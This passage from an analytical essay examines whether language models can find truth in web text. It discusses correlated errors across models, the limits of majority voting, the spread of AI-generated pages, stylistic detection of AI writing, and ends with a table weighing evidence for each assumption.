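Shared authorship would matter less if site owners used many models with different weaknesses. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they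 agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them.

The study of Colombian law shows how shared errors weaken majority voting. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of the shared errors came from flaws in the questions. Two of the ten hardest questions concerned a government resolution that the models hadn't received, and another contained an answer that read "thirty percent (10%)".

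Shared errors also make sources look more accurate than they are. Suppose three sites are each right about 80% of yes-or-no claims. If they erred independently, each pair would have an average agreement of $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, and the three-source formula would correctly give each site an accuracy of 80%. Now suppose that for half of the claims, all three publish the answer of one language model, which is also right 80% of the time. The average agreement becomes

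$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.36 = 0.68,$$

and the formula gives each site an accuracy of $(1+\sqrt{0.68})/2$, or about 91%.

Having another language model check a few claims may not fix this, because its labels could favor sites that use similar models. Kim and colleagues tested this kind of grading by treating one model's answers as correct and scoring the others against them. This method overrated models less accurate than the grading model, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever they matched its own. It underrated models that were more accurate than the grading model.

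AI text can cause these problems even when it is as accurate as human text. According to the abstract that Marginal Revolution quotes, Doležal and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that AI text lowers the factual accuracy of the web, but they did find that it reduces the diversity of ideas. heise online, in *Study: One-third of new websites are AI-generated*, reports that AI-generated websites were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than human-written ones. Agreement between two similar sites is weaker evidence than agreement between two sites that reached the same conclusion independently.

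### Scattered and coherent errors

When errors scatter, a truthful minority can outvote everyone else. Kim and colleagues' figures make it possible to estimate how large that minority must be when the authors are language models. If two wrong answers match 60% of the time, the most popular wrong option must attract at least 60% of the wrong answers. If a share $p$ of models give the correct answer, it leads only if

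$$p > 0.6\,(1-p), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 37.5\%.$$

If errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, any share of correct answers above 25% would be enough. For the questions with more options, the same calculation raises the minimum from about 11% to about 30%. These are averages, so some questions would need a larger share and others a smaller one. Errors may also scatter more widely on the web than on an exam, because exam writers choose plausible wrong options, while a web author can invent any answer.

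Some human errors, such as misremembered dates and typos, are likely to differ from one author to the next, but others are probably shared by many authors. People who repeat a conspiracy theory tend to give the same false explanation because the theory spreads as a story. People can also share a misconception without copying each other, such as the belief that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

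The assumption of scattered errors is most useful for obscure details, such as the year a bridge opened, and least useful for claims that groups of authors dispute. Someone looking for a truthful author type usually cares more about the disputed claims. In a dispute, each side often has a consistent account, so the number of different false answers may be close to one.

Some true statements look like errors because the correct answer depends on the time or place. *MAPLE* gives the example of asking who the president is, which has different answers in different years, and its models learned from news in which the right answer could depend on the country. A method that assumes one true answer per question will treat a Canadian site as wrong for describing Canadian law correctly. Pages from one country would then seem to share a coherent set of false beliefs.

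### Does reliable writing look different?

Finding reliable authors by style works only if their style stays different from that of unreliable authors. Ahdritz and Kleiman give some reason to doubt that it will. They had GPT-4o write the artificial documents for their test and found its imitations of the different sources convincing. An author can therefore sound like an encyclopedia without knowing any more about the subject.

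The similar styles of the real news articles in that test are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers found the 413 pairs by searching for articles with similar wording that appeared within five days of each other. An unreliable article in a very different style would have been less likely to enter the sample.

Chandra and colleagues' evidence on the other side may be weaker than it seems, because a model could do well on their test by noticing deliberately damaged text. They trained a small language model to predict a statement's reliability score from its text. On sites it had not seen in training, its predictions explained 78% of the variation in the scores. However, most of the original statements had high scores, so the researchers created low-scoring examples by changing numbers, replacing words with their opposites, shuffling words and inserting nonsense. Inserting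 random words, for instance, multiplied a statement's score by 0.7. Real misinformation rarely contains shuffled sentences.

The clearest difference in style on today's web may be between human and AI writing. *SlopShape* reports that the structure of commercial blog posts is enough to tell the two apart, with an F1 score of 97.0 on posts from companies the detector hadn't seen in training. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes appear about twice as often on recent pages as in 2023, and that phrases such as "it's not just X, it's Y" have nearly tripled. If a statistician divided current web text into two types by style alone, one type might well be text from language models.

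That division would not help much in finding the truth. A health agency and a supplement seller would be put in the same type if they used the same chatbot. On Wikipedia, though, AI style does seem to indicate lower quality. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, found that detectors flagged more than 5% of new English articles, and that the flagged articles were typically of lower quality and often promoted their authors or took sides in a controversy. Experienced editors had less reason to use a chatbot than newcomers with something to sell, which might explain the link on Wikipedia but not elsewhere.

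The stylistic signs of AI writing may not last either. *SlopShape* cites a test in which detectors' accuracy fell as low as 26% on paraphrased AI text. If rewording can hide the difference between a human and a machine, it can probably hide subtler differences between careful and careless authors.

### Is most text right?

The assumption that most authors are right is probably safe for ordinary facts, since few pages get the capital of France wrong. Chandra and colleagues' data are consistent with this, since most statements had reliability scores between 0.8 and 1.0 before they damaged any text. But these scores came from ratings of whole sites, so they don't show how many of the statements were true. The sites also had to be prominent enough for rating services to review them, and the rabbit breeder's site would not be.

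The known exceptions, such as the height of Mount Everest and the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, show that majorities can be wrong. They don't show how often, because people collected many of them as examples of the majority being wrong.

Changing facts are a less obvious problem. Bestvater and colleagues note that a random sample of the web mixes old and new pages. If a court overturns a rule today, pages that state the old rule may outnumber pages that state the new one for years, and all their authors may have been right when they wrote them. Language models have the same problem. In the study of Colombian law, only one of the 15 models correctly answered a question that depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling. The researchers attribute this to the ruling being too recent for the models' training data.

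Accuracy also varies by subject, though the available figures are for language models, not web authors. On average, the models in that study were right about 80% of the time in labor, tax and civil law and 71% in procedural and administrative law. A majority vote would usually give the right answer in all of these areas. Accuracy could be measured for web text by drawing random pages on each subject and checking their claims against outside evidence. Disputed claims would have to be counted separately, because the majority could be wrong about all of them even if average accuracy were high.

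If most text is wrong about a disputed question, text about the sources might still help. People often say which newspapers they trust, and a model could learn these reputations without checking any claims. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested a simple version of this by counting how many documents in several public corpora contained both a source's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts didn't match models' preference ranking of the sources. The test is crude, because critics also use the phrase when they accuse a newspaper of having no standards, and the models' actual training data wasn't public. Still, the result suggests that models' preferences depend on more than how often a source appears near words of praise.

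### The evidence for each assumption

| Assumption | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A model can tell which claims share an author | Pages hold many claims, but corpora usually drop web addresses; Gao and colleagues found that restoring them speeds up training | Mostly met within a page, but not across pages |
| An author type is equally reliable on different subjects | Ratings give one score per site; language models keep roughly the same ranking across ten areas of law | Untested for web authors |
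| False claims appear together | The count by Ravfogel and colleagues covers events that articles say didn't happen | Plausible, but not measured |
| Authors make mistakes independently | Copies survive cleaning, about a quarter of pages contain AI text, and Kim and colleagues found that models share errors | Clearly false |
| False claims differ from one another | Wrong answers by language models match two to three times as often as chance; popular misconceptions have one common wrong answer | Doubtful for disputed claims, more reasonable for obscure details |
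| Reliable authors have a distinct style | Ahdritz and Kleiman found that a model can imitate reliable sources; the clearest stylistic difference may now be between human and AI text | Weak, and probably getting weaker |
| Most authors are right | Rated sites mostly have high scores, but misconceptions and outdated facts are known exceptions | Probably true of ordinary facts, unknown for disputed ones |
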